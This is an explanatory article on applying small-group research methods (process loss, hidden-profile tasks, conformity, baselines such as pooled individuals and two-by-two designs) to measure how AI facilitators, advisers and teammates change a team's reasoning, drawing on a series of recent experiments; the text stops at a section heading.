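# Using research on group decision-making to measure how AI changes a team's reasoning

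## What small-group research studies and what it offers the evaluation of AI

Small-group research is a branch of social psychology that studies how people work, judge and decide together, and how the result compares with what the same people would have managed alone. Experiments of this kind go back to the 1890s. Researchers have since developed standard tasks, such as pulling a rope, listing ideas or choosing among job candidates, and ways to measure what happens while a group works on them. Teams now bring AI into their meetings, but the usual tests score only the AI's answers or the team's answers. The methods of small-group research can help evaluators measure what the people do between receiving a question and answering it.

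Suppose an employer gives a three-person hiring committee an AI assistant, and over the following months the committee decides faster and more often unanimously. The assistant may be helping the members lay out what each of them knows, so that the case for one candidate becomes clear sooner. Or the members may have stopped reading the files closely and agree because they all start from the same AI summary. An accuracy score can't distinguish between these explanations. If the AI picks the right candidate in 80% of test cases, a committee that copies it will also score 80%, but so could one that checks everything and makes its own mistakes. The copying committee will be wrong in exactly the cases where the AI is wrong, and the employer was relying on the committee to catch those errors.

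*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this case. The researchers put 414 people into 138 groups of three, and each group used text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Some groups worked without help. In the others, GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute and argued against early agreement, either in the shared chat or in private messages to each member. The model did not know which candidate was best. Among groups without the model, 32.6% agreed on the right candidate, compared with 56.5% of groups with it. The shared and private versions had the same result, with 26 of 46 groups agreeing on the right candidate in each. Members did not reply to each other any faster with the model than without it.

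The discussions may have differed even though the scores were equal. Groups with the shared facilitator brought up, on average, 2.3 of the facts about the best candidate that only one member had seen, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, which chance could explain. Chance could also explain the gap between 1.9 and 2.3, so the evidence that the two kinds of facilitator worked in different ways is weak. An AI could also raise the score merely by turning two-to-one votes into unanimous ones, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote were in fact more than four times as high in groups with AI as in groups without it.

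### What a group could do and what it does

The psychologist Ivan Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers often failed to distinguish what groups accomplish from what they are able to accomplish. His remedy was a simple relation, which Jorgensen (1973), in *Group Size*, used to predict how groups would score on multiple-choice questions:

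actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

Potential productivity is what a group would achieve if it combined its members' knowledge and effort perfectly. Process loss is the gap between that and what the group achieves. Steiner attributed the gap to motivation loss, in which members try less hard than they would alone, and coordination loss, in which they try hard but combine their contributions badly.

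Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, separated the effects of reduced effort and poor coordination by having students shout as loudly as they could. If one person shouting alone produces 100 units of sound, six people could produce 600. Real groups of six produced 36% of that potential, or 216 units. The experimenters also had students in blindfolds and headphones shout alone while believing that five others were shouting with them. Other people's timing could not affect the result, so only reduced effort could explain the drop to 74% of potential, or 444 units for six. Of the 384 units missing from the real groups, 156 were therefore lost to reduced effort and 228 to poor coordination, such as voices out of step and sound waves that cancelled each other.

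When a group makes a decision, coordination can fail in less physical ways, such as when the group doesn't adopt a correct solution that one member has already found. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes a 1954 study of US Air Force crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner, who had the lowest status. Crews failed to adopt the right solution one time in ten when the pilot had found it before the discussion, but a third of the time when the gunner had.

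For problems like these, where a group must settle on one solution, Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck set the potential at the performance of the best member. Some invented numbers show what happens to this sum when an AI joins. Let each of three committee members, alone, find the right candidate half the time, with errors that are independent of each other. At least one of them is right in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of cases, and that is the committee's potential. If the committee decides correctly in 70% of cases, its process loss is 17.5 points. Now add an AI that is right 80% of the time, again independently. The potential rises to 1 − (0.5³ × 0.2) = 97.5%. Say the committee now decides correctly in 80% of cases. Accuracy is up ten points and the process loss is still 17.5, which looks like a healthy team with a better resource. A committee that had stopped thinking and copied the AI would produce the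 same figures. (In practice people and AI often make the same mistakes, and that lowers the potential.)

Later researchers added a term for process gains, since groups sometimes achieve more than their members would by working separately. They also added a third source of losses and gains, members' individual capability at that moment. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the example of people listing ideas for protecting the environment, where one person's remark about car traffic can lead another to ideas they would never have had alone, or can fix everyone's attention on cars. An early suggestion from an AI could plausibly have either effect.

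### Where a decision can go wrong

Process loss is a total, so an evaluator who wants to know which part of a decision an AI has affected needs narrower concepts. Four of them cover most parts of a decision.

A hidden profile is a group task in which members can find the best option only by combining facts that different people hold. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give a small example. Seven facts favour option A and four favour option B. All three members know the four facts for B but only one of the facts for A; the other six are split among them, two each. Every member therefore sees three reasons for A and four for B, and starts the discussion preferring the wrong option. The task exposes shared-information bias, a group's tendency to raise facts that everyone already knows more than facts that only one member knows.

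Social loafing means putting less effort into a task done collectively than into the same task done alone, as the shouting students did. A hiring committee member might skim the files because two colleagues, and now an AI, will read them too. A transcript of the meeting may not show this reduced effort.

Conformity is changing one's stated or private judgment to match that of others. People conform to gain acceptance or avoid disapproval (normative influence), and because they treat other people's judgments as evidence (informational influence). Informational influence is often sensible, but both kinds affect the judgments people state, so three votes may no longer be three independent judgments of the case.

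In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis applied that term to poor decisions made when members' wish to agree overrides their appraisal of the alternatives. He drew the idea from American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In his account, members of a close-knit group suppress their own criticism without meaning to, which he distinguished from keeping quiet out of fear. He wrote that such groups consider only a few courses of action, often just two, and do not reconsider their first preference when they learn of its risks.

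These overlap in practice. If one member of the committee says nothing for half an hour, she may have no facts that the others lack, she may not have read the files, or she may disagree and want to avoid a scene. Researchers can't tell which from her silence alone, and each explanation needs a different test.

### Adviser, facilitator, teammate

The meaning of a measure also depends on the AI's role. An AI adviser gives a recommendation, while an AI facilitator steers the discussion without taking a side. An AI teammate takes part as a member of the group. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes such a teammate as sharing in the division of labour and in the discussion that leads to decisions, with humans still responsible for the final decision. Research so far has focused heavily on AI advisers. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026)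 counted 32 experimental studies in which the AI advised others and 2 in which it managed them.

How often people end up agreeing with the AI means different things depending on the AI's role. If the AI is an adviser, this measures reliance, and whether a high rate is good depends on whether the advice was right. A facilitator that takes no side gives members nothing to agree with, so the evaluator has to measure how soon they agree with one another. If the AI is a teammate, agreement might be conformity or a fair response to a good argument, and the evaluator can't begin to separate the two without a record of what each person thought beforehand. A teammate with facts of its own can also increase the total number of facts raised while the people contribute fewer than before, so the evaluator should count the humans' facts separately.

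*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) separates facilitation from advice by distinguishing process interventions from content interventions. Process interventions manage time, participation and summaries, while content interventions add the facilitator's own judgment or information, for instance by advocating an option. A facilitator can easily slip from the first kind into the second, and the GPT-5 facilitator in the hiring experiment arguably did. It was instructed to respond to an early consensus by naming a rival candidate and giving strong reasons for choosing that person. This is advocacy, even from a model that doesn't have the right answer, and a useful check would be whether members drifted towards whichever candidate it named.

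An AI's role may also change during a meeting. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), members of student project teams wanted an AI that could switch between advising, translating between disciplines and challenging the team, though they did not see these roles as equally neutral. An evaluator of such a system would have to label its role in each message.

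The word "team" in a study's title does not reliably indicate whether the study examined how people work together. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teaming, examined whether studies described their results in individual-level or team-level terms. Individual-level terms were used in 18 of the 27 records where one human kept the final decision, and team-level terms in 23 of the 29 where a team shared responsibility. Evidence that one person trusts an adviser about the right amount is useful, but it does not show how several people coordinate.

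### Outcome, process and report

An outcome measure records whether the group's decision was right. A process measure records what the group did while deciding, including which facts came up, who spoke, and who changed position. A report measure records the members' own accounts, usually given on rating scales afterwards.

Alsobay and colleagues took all three kinds of measurement and found a clear change only in process. They had 281 groups of five choose a host city for a sporting event, a hidden-profile task in which every member's own information favoured the same wrong city. Seventy of the groups had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as facilitator. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator, and in 61% of them every member contributed at least one new fact, against 39%. But 23% of them chose the best city, against 31% of the groups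 without a facilitator, a difference well within chance. Members gave similar ratings to the workload, the group's productivity and their own influence whether or not they had a facilitator. An evaluator who looked only at the decisions or only at the questionnaires would have concluded that the AI made no difference, while one who only counted facts would have concluded that it helped.

In the hiring experiment, accuracy did rise by 24 percentage points, but members' ratings of their group's discussion did not change. Two experiments with strangers in a text chat are limited evidence, and newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5. Still, the results give reason not to rely on members' impressions to detect a change in how a group reasons.

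Janis gives reason to doubt such impressions, because members of a group tend to take silence for consent and so can sincerely report an agreement that does not exist. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, objected to the Bay of Pigs plan in a memorandum but then kept largely quiet in the meetings. He later described their "curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". But members' reports can also reveal dissent that a transcript would miss. A transcript of those meetings would have contained almost none of Schlesinger's objections, whereas he would have stated them at once if someone had asked him privately.

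Process measures need a different kind of care, because a group can do more of something that doesn't affect its decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A count of all the facts mentioned would have included the shared facts, which had no such effect.

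Researchers developed these measures for groups of people only, and assumed that each member can get bored, has some stake in what the others think, and knows a few things the others don't. An AI only partly fits that description, and its presence may change how well the people fit it. An evaluator therefore needs to determine which measures still work on a team that includes an AI and which need changing first.

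## Choosing the teams to test and what to compare them with

An evaluator can learn little from measuring a team with an AI without comparing the result with something else. Suppose a hiring committee with an AI assistant discusses twenty facts and picks the right candidate. The committee or the assistant might have made the same choice alone. Six comparisons help to distinguish such possibilities.

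| Compare the team with AI against | To find out |
|---|---|
| The team without AI | Whether anything changed when the AI arrived |
| The team with a one-line instruction | Whether the AI does more than a reminder would |
| The team with an extra human | Whether any additional member would have helped as much |
| One person with AI | Whether colleagues add anything once one person has the AI |
| Pooled individuals | Whether discussion adds anything to separate answers |
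| The AI alone | Whether the people add anything to the AI |

The obvious comparison is with teams that don't have AI. If the evaluator assigns enough teams at random, the difference in scores is a fair estimate of what the AI changed, but it also includes the effects of anything else that only the AI teams received. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with staff of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, people who worked with the AI also had an hour's training in how to prompt it. Thinking about how to ask questions about consumer products for that long might help by itself.

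An AI can also help merely by reminding people of something. If an AI facilitator mainly asks members what else is in their files, a one-line reminder on the screen might work as well, and it costs nothing. If adding a fourth person to a committee of three helps as much as adding the AI, the benefit comes from having one more member. The extra person should get the same files and role as the AI, or the comparison will also pick up the effects of those differences.

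The other three comparisons take away people or their discussion. One person with AI is the cheapest arrangement that keeps a human involved, so a committee that does no better is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. Pooled individuals are the same number of people as the team, but they work alone and the evaluator combines their answers afterwards, for instance by majority vote. Each of them should have the AI too, because otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of the AI.

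An evaluator who tests the AI alone on a hidden profile should give it every member's file, because an employer who did without the committee could supply them all. A model that sees only the shared facts will probably choose the wrong option, making the committee look more useful than it is. This comparison makes sense even for an AI facilitator that takes no side, since the underlying model could have given an answer.

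### What people add to the AI

A team with AI can beat a team without AI even if its human members add nothing to what the AI would achieve alone, or make the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, a gain of 14 points, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which scored 73% alone. The gain over people alone was smaller for the birds, at 9 points, but the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone, which it did not do for the hotel reviews.

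Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results of this kind from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All the experiments had measured people alone, the AI alone and the combination. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. They calculated it in two ways:

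augmentation = (human with AI − human alone) / standard deviation

synergy = (human with AI − the better of human alone and AI alone) / standard deviation

Augmentation averaged 0.64, so people did a good deal better with AI than without it. Synergy averaged −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average people and AI together did worse than the stronger of the two would have done alone.

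The average combines positive synergy (0.46) where people were better than the AI to begin with and negative synergy (−0.54) where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI, which would matter because humans made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Synergy was also negative (−0.27) for decisions between fixed options. It was 0.19 for tasks in which people created something, but that figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. A hiring committee chooses between fixed options, and current models are probably better than its members at some of the work, so it belongs to the group with negative synergy in both comparisons.

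In *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering only generative AI, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Average augmentation was 0.53 and average synergy was −0.35, much the same pattern as before from almost entirely different studies. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, so for the other 91% a reader can't tell whether the people did better or worse than the AI would have done by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and results varied widely between experiments, so neither average reliably predicts how a particular team will do.

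Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. It found tentative evidence that synergy was higher in studies that gave this feedback. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also got the feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't. An evaluator should therefore give a test team as much chance to learn the AI's weaknesses as the real team would have.

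An employer can't let the AI decide alone when the law or ordinary caution requires a human decision. The AI's score when working alone is still useful, because it indicates how much accuracy the committee loses when it overrules good advice.

### What discussion adds

Both meta-analyses use a human alone as the baseline, so they don't show what colleagues add to each other. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, studied this with 46 master's students and 19 logic puzzles. The "AI" was a mock-up with scripted answers, 13 right and 6 wrong. The wrong answers were seeded errors, mistakes planted to test whether a team catches them. The researchers put all six after the ninth puzzle so that students would first come to trust the system. Twenty-two students worked alone with the AI, and the others worked in groups of four. Everyone first answered each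 puzzle privately. Some groups then saw the AI's answer and discussed it. Others discussed the puzzle and settled on an answer before seeing the AI's.

The groups that discussed first provide most of the comparisons in one place. (The paper gives six as the total number of groups, but its statistics imply seven, four of which discussed first and so gave 76 answers between them.)

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
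|---|---|
| Pooled individuals without AI, votes weighted by confidence | 50% |
| Group after discussion, before seeing the AI's answer | 58% |
| AI alone | 68% |
| One person with AI | 69% |
| Group after discussion and AI advice | 75% |

Discussion cut the number of errors from 38 to 32, and the AI's advice then cut it to 19. In these groups, the advice removed about twice as many errors as the discussion, which fits poorly with the paper's abstract, where deliberation with peers is called the most powerful booster of human performance. Some of the second reduction may have come from the extra minute the groups got to talk when they saw the AI's answer.

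Groups that saw the AI's answer first ended at 79%. Both kinds of group did better than the AI alone, but chance could explain the margins, even though the statistical tests were lenient because they treated every puzzle as a separate trial when only three or four groups had produced all the answers. Members of a group influence each other, so an evaluator should count teams rather than puzzles. Natali and colleagues also don't report a pooled score for people who each had the AI. Without one, we can't tell whether the groups did better than single people with AI because of discussion or just because they had four members.

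### Replacing a person also removes a person

Many teams will meet AI as a replacement for a colleague, and experiments often copy this by replacing one team member with a model. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recruited people through Prolific, an online panel, and randomly assigned each person a human partner or GPT-4o. The final sample had 1,258 people with an AI partner and 493 human pairs. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared online workspace. The AI could chat, write, edit and choose or generate images, but only a human could submit an ad.

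People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more ads than people with a human partner, but human-AI teams submitted fewer ads per team than human pairs. A companion paper, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), reports that human-AI teams submitted 7,266 of the experiment's 11,024 ads. That works out at 5.8 ads per person with an AI partner and 3.9 per person with a human one, or 5.8 per human-AI team and 7.6 per human pair. The same data can therefore support both "AI makes teams more productive" and "AI makes teams less productive", depending on whether one divides by people or by teams.

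Neither figure isolates the AI's effect, because the swap changed two things at once. It added an AI and it took away a person. Someone working entirely alone might also have made 5.8 ads, with no partner to consult and nobody else to confirm each submission, as human pairs had to. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they can't tell, since they had no condition in which people worked alone. A little algebra shows what is missing:

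(one person with AI − two people) = (one person with AI − one person) − (two people − one person)

The left side is the effect of the swap, and the right side contains the AI's contribution to one person and the contribution of a second person. An evaluator can separate the two contributions only by also testing one person without AI. Adding a test of two people with AI completes a two-by-two design, in which the number of people and the presence of AI vary independently. For a committee of three that might lose a member, the four conditions would be three people and two people, each with and without AI.

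*The Cybernetic Teammate* used this design. In the study, 791 Procter & Gamble employees developed product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. Expert evaluators who did not know which condition each proposal came from then scored the proposals from 1 to 10. The table shows average quality in standard deviations above the average for people who worked alone without AI.

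| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Replacing a colleague with the AI raised quality by 0.13, the difference between what the AI added to a lone worker's score (0.37) and what a colleague added (0.24). If the two contributions had added up, pairs with AI would have reached about 0.62. But the AI added only 0.15 to a pair's score, a difference that chance could explain, and a colleague added only 0.02 for someone who already had the AI. Judging by average quality, there is almost no sign that the second person contributed anything once the first had the AI.

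The results differ slightly for the best proposals. Individuals without AI had a 5.8% chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth, and the chance for pairs with AI was 9.2 percentage points higher. Pairs with AI also produced top-tenth proposals more often than individuals with AI, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). A company that will develop only its few best ideas might care more about the chance of a top proposal than about average quality.

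Some researchers keep the number of seats constant instead. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) used groups of three with no, one or two AI members. This rules out some effects of group size, but each added AI still replaces a person. The study partly addresses this problem by having every person do the task alone before and after the group discussion. Comparing the two scores shows whether the remaining people improved, regardless of the group's score. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment with groups ranging from three humans to three AIs. The all-AI condition is the natural "AI alone" comparison when an employer is considering replacing the whole team.

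A team's performance can depend on what people believe about a teammate as well as on what the teammate can do. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI, and the teams still did worse than all-human teams, especially on harder tasks. The paper attributes some of the gap to the "AI" adapting poorly to the team's communication, so the AI label may not explain all of it. To measure the label's effect, an evaluator could tell some teams that a member is an AI and leave others to guess. But those left to guess may find it easy, since 94.5% of people with an AI partner in Ju and Aral's study worked it out without being told.

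### Strangers in a laboratory

Laboratory teams are usually strangers who meet for about an hour, often online. The researcher can give every team the same problem with a known answer, collect private judgments before the discussion, plant errors in the AI's advice and record everything. All of this is hard to do with a real hiring committee, where nobody knows for certain who the best candidate was.

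Ju and Aral's software logged every message and keystroke. People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. Independent raters scored their ads 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images on a seven-point scale. Their ads were also more similar in wording. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times, and found no overall difference in clicks, cost per click or viewing time. Only the ads were tested in the field, though Ju and Aral call the study a field experiment. The teams were strangers who each earned $9 for a session of about 46 minutes.

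Another advantage of a laboratory experiment is that it can be repeated with the same protocol when a new model appears, which happens often. *Pairit* (2026) describes plans to share the files that configure an experiment, so that other laboratories can rerun it on the platform that Ju and Aral used. (The paper's authors co-founded the company that develops the platform.) The AI may also vary within one experiment. Ju and Aral randomly gave each copy of GPT-4o a different personality profile, so their results are averages over many versions of the same partner.

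Strangers, however, lack much of what shapes a real team's behavior. They have no shared history and don't know who is good at what. None of them can promote or fire another, and they risk little by disagreeing with people they will never see again. Laboratory studies might therefore underestimate how readily a junior member gives way to a manager who agrees with the AI. Participants' motives matter too. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did.

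Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teaming. Games were a common setting, and the review called for more studies that follow teams over time in their normal setting. Laboratory results are most convincing on the direction of an effect, such as whether an AI makes people mention more of the facts that only they hold, and less convincing on how large that effect would be in an established committee.

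### Working teams

The Procter & Gamble experiment is closer to real work. Participants were employees who had been at the company for about eleven years on average. They worked on real problems, and the best proposals went to the heads of their business units. But the researchers formed the pairs at random, most partners hardly knew each other, and they worked together only in a one-day online workshop. The study is therefore good evidence about expertise but weaker evidence about how an established team changes.

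It does show why an evaluator should look at separate steps of the work. Each person or pair wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. The ideas were better on average with AI, but pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% in the conditions with AI. The final proposals were still better with AI because the improvement in the ideas outweighed the poorer choices. The paper treats the difference in choosing as suggestive. If it is real, a score for the finished proposal alone would miss the decline in judgment, which matters for hiring committees because their work is mostly judging.

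Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their proposals, but that alone does not show they had stopped thinking, since someone can question a model for an hour and then use its wording. The researchers also transcribed the pairs' conversations, but their reported results come mainly from the ideas, proposals, questionnaires and AI logs. The experiment therefore provides much better evidence about what pairs produced than about how they reasoned together.

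To study existing teams, an employer can introduce the AI in stages, which is called a staggered roll-out. Suppose a company has twelve hiring committees and draws lots to give four the assistant in March, four in May and four in July. The evaluator measures all twelve from January, then compares each committee before and after it gets the assistant. The committees still waiting show what would have happened without it. If applications double in April, for example, every committee will be busier, so the evaluator won't mistake the rush for an effect of the AI. Managers may also accept this design more easily than a permanent control group, since every committee eventually gets the tool.

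The order in which committees get the assistant has to be random. If the keenest committees go first, the early results will partly measure keenness. Members who sit on two committees can carry habits from one to the other, and people in a committee still waiting for the assistant may already use a chatbot on their own. The effect may also change with practice, so the evaluator should compare committees at the same number of weeks after they got the assistant as well as on the same date. If the supplier replaces the model in June, committees that start in March and July will have started with different systems, so the evaluator needs a record of which version each meeting used.

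During a roll-out, the company can see who was hired but rarely learns how the rejected candidates would have done, so it usually can't tell whether a committee chose the best one. One solution is to have every committee judge a few constructed hiring cases with a known best candidate, both before and after it gets the AI. In real cases, the evaluator can still measure how the committee reaches its decision, for instance by counting how many members form an opinion before they read the AI's summary.

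That usually means recording meetings, and people may behave differently when they know that someone will read the transcript. They might prepare more carefully, or keep a half-formed doubt to themselves. If the evaluator records every committee, much of this should cancel out in the comparison. But many AI meeting assistants make transcripts, so a committee may first be recorded on the day it gets the AI. Any change could then come from either the AI or the recording. It's safer to begin recording all the committees some weeks before the first one gets the AI, and to discard the earliest meetings while people get used to being recorded. The evaluator can also check whether measures that don't require a recording, such as meeting length or the share of unanimous votes, shifted when recording began.

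### Simulated members

Because real teams are expensive to assemble, researchers may want to fill most of the seats with language models. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested whether this works for measuring leadership. They had 249 people each lead six groups of three human followers and six groups of three GPT-4o followers. Half the leaders started with the human groups and half with the AI groups. The groups worked on hidden-profile puzzles, such as identifying a rare fish and the virus that had infected it. Leaders held some of the clues and had to ask their followers for the rest. They then divided 100 points among five possible answers according to how likely they thought each one was.

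Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one below solved 10%. People who led humans well also tended to lead the AI followers well, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two scores. A score based on six puzzles is imprecise, and imprecision in either test lowers the correlation, so Weidmann and colleagues corrected for it and got 0.81. When they controlled for skills such as typing speed and solving the puzzles alone, the correlation was 0.52, or 0.69 with the correction for imprecision.

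The corrected figures show that the two tests largely measure the same ability. But an employer assessing one person has only that person's rough score, so the uncorrected correlation of 0.67 is a better guide. At that correlation, differences in AI-test scores account for about 45% (0.67²) of the variation in scores with human followers. The share falls to about 27% when the skills a person could show alone are excluded. The AI version cost $23 per participant, against $114 for the human one, and didn't require bringing four people together at the same time.

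This result supports using AI followers to compare leaders on this kind of puzzle, but it does not establish that AI followers behave like people. Leaders who used more positive language did better with human followers, but the link was weaker and less certain with AI ones. Some leaders also said that strong human followers were better at filtering information and sometimes suggested a strategy. A high correlation also does not mean that the scores are at the right level. If AI followers handed over every clue at the first request, all leaders would do better than they would with people, but their ranking might hardly change. An evaluator who used such followers to estimate how much information a human team loses would greatly underestimate the loss.

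The groups' structure also limits what the study can validate. Followers could talk only to the leader, so they had no chance to persuade each other, fall silent after a colleague spoke, or leave the work to someone else. An evaluator of AI in teams needs to know about these reactions, and would need separate evidence that simulated members reproduce them. The test also risks being circular if the AI under test and the simulated members run on the same model, since they may understand each other better than people would. Simulated members are more useful for rehearsal, where they can reveal that a puzzle is too easy or an instruction is ambiguous before the evaluator pays people to take part.

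## Testing whether a team shares and uses what its members know

In a hidden-profile task, the researcher writes every fact and decides which members receive it. An evaluator can therefore compare what a team said with what its members knew and list the facts that never came up, which nobody can do after an ordinary meeting. The evaluator can then see whether an AI in the meeting changes the result.

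### Building the task

Stasser and Titus wrote 16 facts about each of three candidates for student body president, using other students' ratings of how desirable and important each fact was. By those ratings, candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. Of the students who read the full profiles, 67% preferred A.

The researchers then divided the same facts among groups of four. Each member's sheet listed all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, a different two for each member. It also listed all four of B's good points but only one bad point. Together, each group still had every fact, but 61% of these students started out preferring B and only 25% preferred A. In another version, half of each group received sheets that favoured B and the other half received sheets that favoured C.

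Of the 18 groups whose members all had the full profiles, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions. In the version that favoured B throughout, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. All seven groups with divided facts that chose A had at least two members who had preferred A from the start, so there is little sign that any group discovered A's merits by talking.

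This design needs the groups with full profiles because they show how often people choose the best option when nothing is hidden. The drop from 83% to 18% must therefore come from dividing the facts. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making*, combined 65 studies of this kind and also found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Groups decided better when they covered more of the unshared facts.

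The city task that Alsobay and colleagues used has five members and three invented cities, Eldoron, Myloria and Cragnio, with ten facts about each. A good fact counts as +1, a bad fact as −1 and a neutral one as 0. Each member saw only 14 or 15 of the 30 facts, chosen to give these scores:

| Sheet | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue | 2 | 3 | 1 |
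| Orange | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Green, Pink and Red (each) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

All five members learned that Eldoron is humid, for instance, but only one learned that it is a top tourist destination. If members follow their sheets, all five will vote for Myloria without discussion. Averaging their scores also favors Myloria, 3 to 1.4. Combining the members' separate answers therefore fails whatever method the evaluator uses, and a group can do better only by exchanging facts.

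The scoring assumes that people read each fact as the designers meant it and weigh all the facts equally. Alsobay and colleagues asked 119 other people to rate the facts, and most ratings came out as intended, though some neutral facts leaned positive. Even so, a group that cares a lot about nightlife could choose Myloria for good reasons. The experiment had no groups in which every member saw all 30 facts, so we don't know how many such groups would have chosen Eldoron.

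An evaluator can build a hiring version in the same way, by writing the candidates' files, having outsiders rate each fact, dividing the facts among the sheets, and checking that people who read a single sheet prefer the wrong candidate. The facts should be new, since a model may have seen the published tasks in its training data. The evaluator must also decide whether members may keep their sheets during the discussion. Stasser and Titus collected them beforehand, so their groups could fail because members forgot facts as well as because they didn't share them. In the city task, members could read their sheets throughout.

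### Measuring what comes up

The simplest measure is the number of distinct facts that members raise, which can range from 0 to 30 in the city task. The GPT-4o facilitator increased it by about three. Alsobay and colleagues also tested two other kinds of help. A reminder at the start that members might have different information added 1.3 facts, and a human volunteer with the same core instructions as GPT-4o added 0.4. Chance could explain both gains. GPT-4o beat the reminder by 1.6 facts and the volunteer by 2.5, so it seems to have done more than remind people to share.

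A facilitator could also raise the count just by making people talk more. Dividing by the length of the discussion guards against this:

facts per message = distinct facts raised / messages sent by members

Groups with GPT-4o sent about as many messages as the other groups and raised roughly one more fact per 15 messages than groups without help.

The next measure shows whether a group examined all its options or mostly its favourite. It is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a group raises x, y and z facts about three options, then

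Gini = (|x − y| + |x − z| + |y − z|) / (3 × (x + y + z))

A group that discusses six facts about each city scores 0, which is perfectly even. A group that discusses three, nine and six facts scores 12/54, or 0.22. GPT-4o lowered the average score by 0.05. An even discussion is not always better, though, because a group short of time may do well to drop a hopeless option early.

In a hidden profile, a silent member may be the only person who knows a decisive fact. The smallest individual contribution records this risk:

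smallest individual contribution = new facts raised by the member who raised the fewest

A fact counts as new only for the first person to mention it. GPT-4o raised this measure by 0.4 facts on average but did not change the largest contribution. Most of the gain probably came from members who would otherwise have added nothing, since the conditions did not clearly differ among groups in which everyone added something. GPT-4o addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human volunteers. Some members said this reminded them to share, while others felt singled out.

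None of these measures distinguishes common facts from unshared ones. Shared-information bias does:

shared-information bias = share of common facts raised / (share of common facts raised + share of unshared facts raised)

Suppose a hiring committee has 16 shared facts, which everyone knows, and 24 unshared facts, which only one member knows. It raises 12 of the shared facts (75%) and 9 of the unshared ones (37.5%). Its bias toward shared facts is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.375) = 67%, where 50% means no bias and 100% means that only shared facts came up.

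Part of this bias can arise even if nobody prefers to talk about common facts. As Stasser and Titus pointed out, a fact that more people know has more chances of being mentioned. If each of three members has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact on their sheet, an unshared fact comes up 40% of the time, but a common fact comes up 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time, and the bias is already 66%. An AI teammate that recites everything it knows can also shift the figure without any preference for common facts.

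The ratio also doesn't show how much of its information a team shared. A committee that raises 4 of the 16 common facts and 6 of the 24 unshared ones gets a perfect score of 50%, though it has left out three-quarters of what it knows. An evaluator should report the percentage of each kind of fact the team raised as well as the ratio.

### Raising facts and using them

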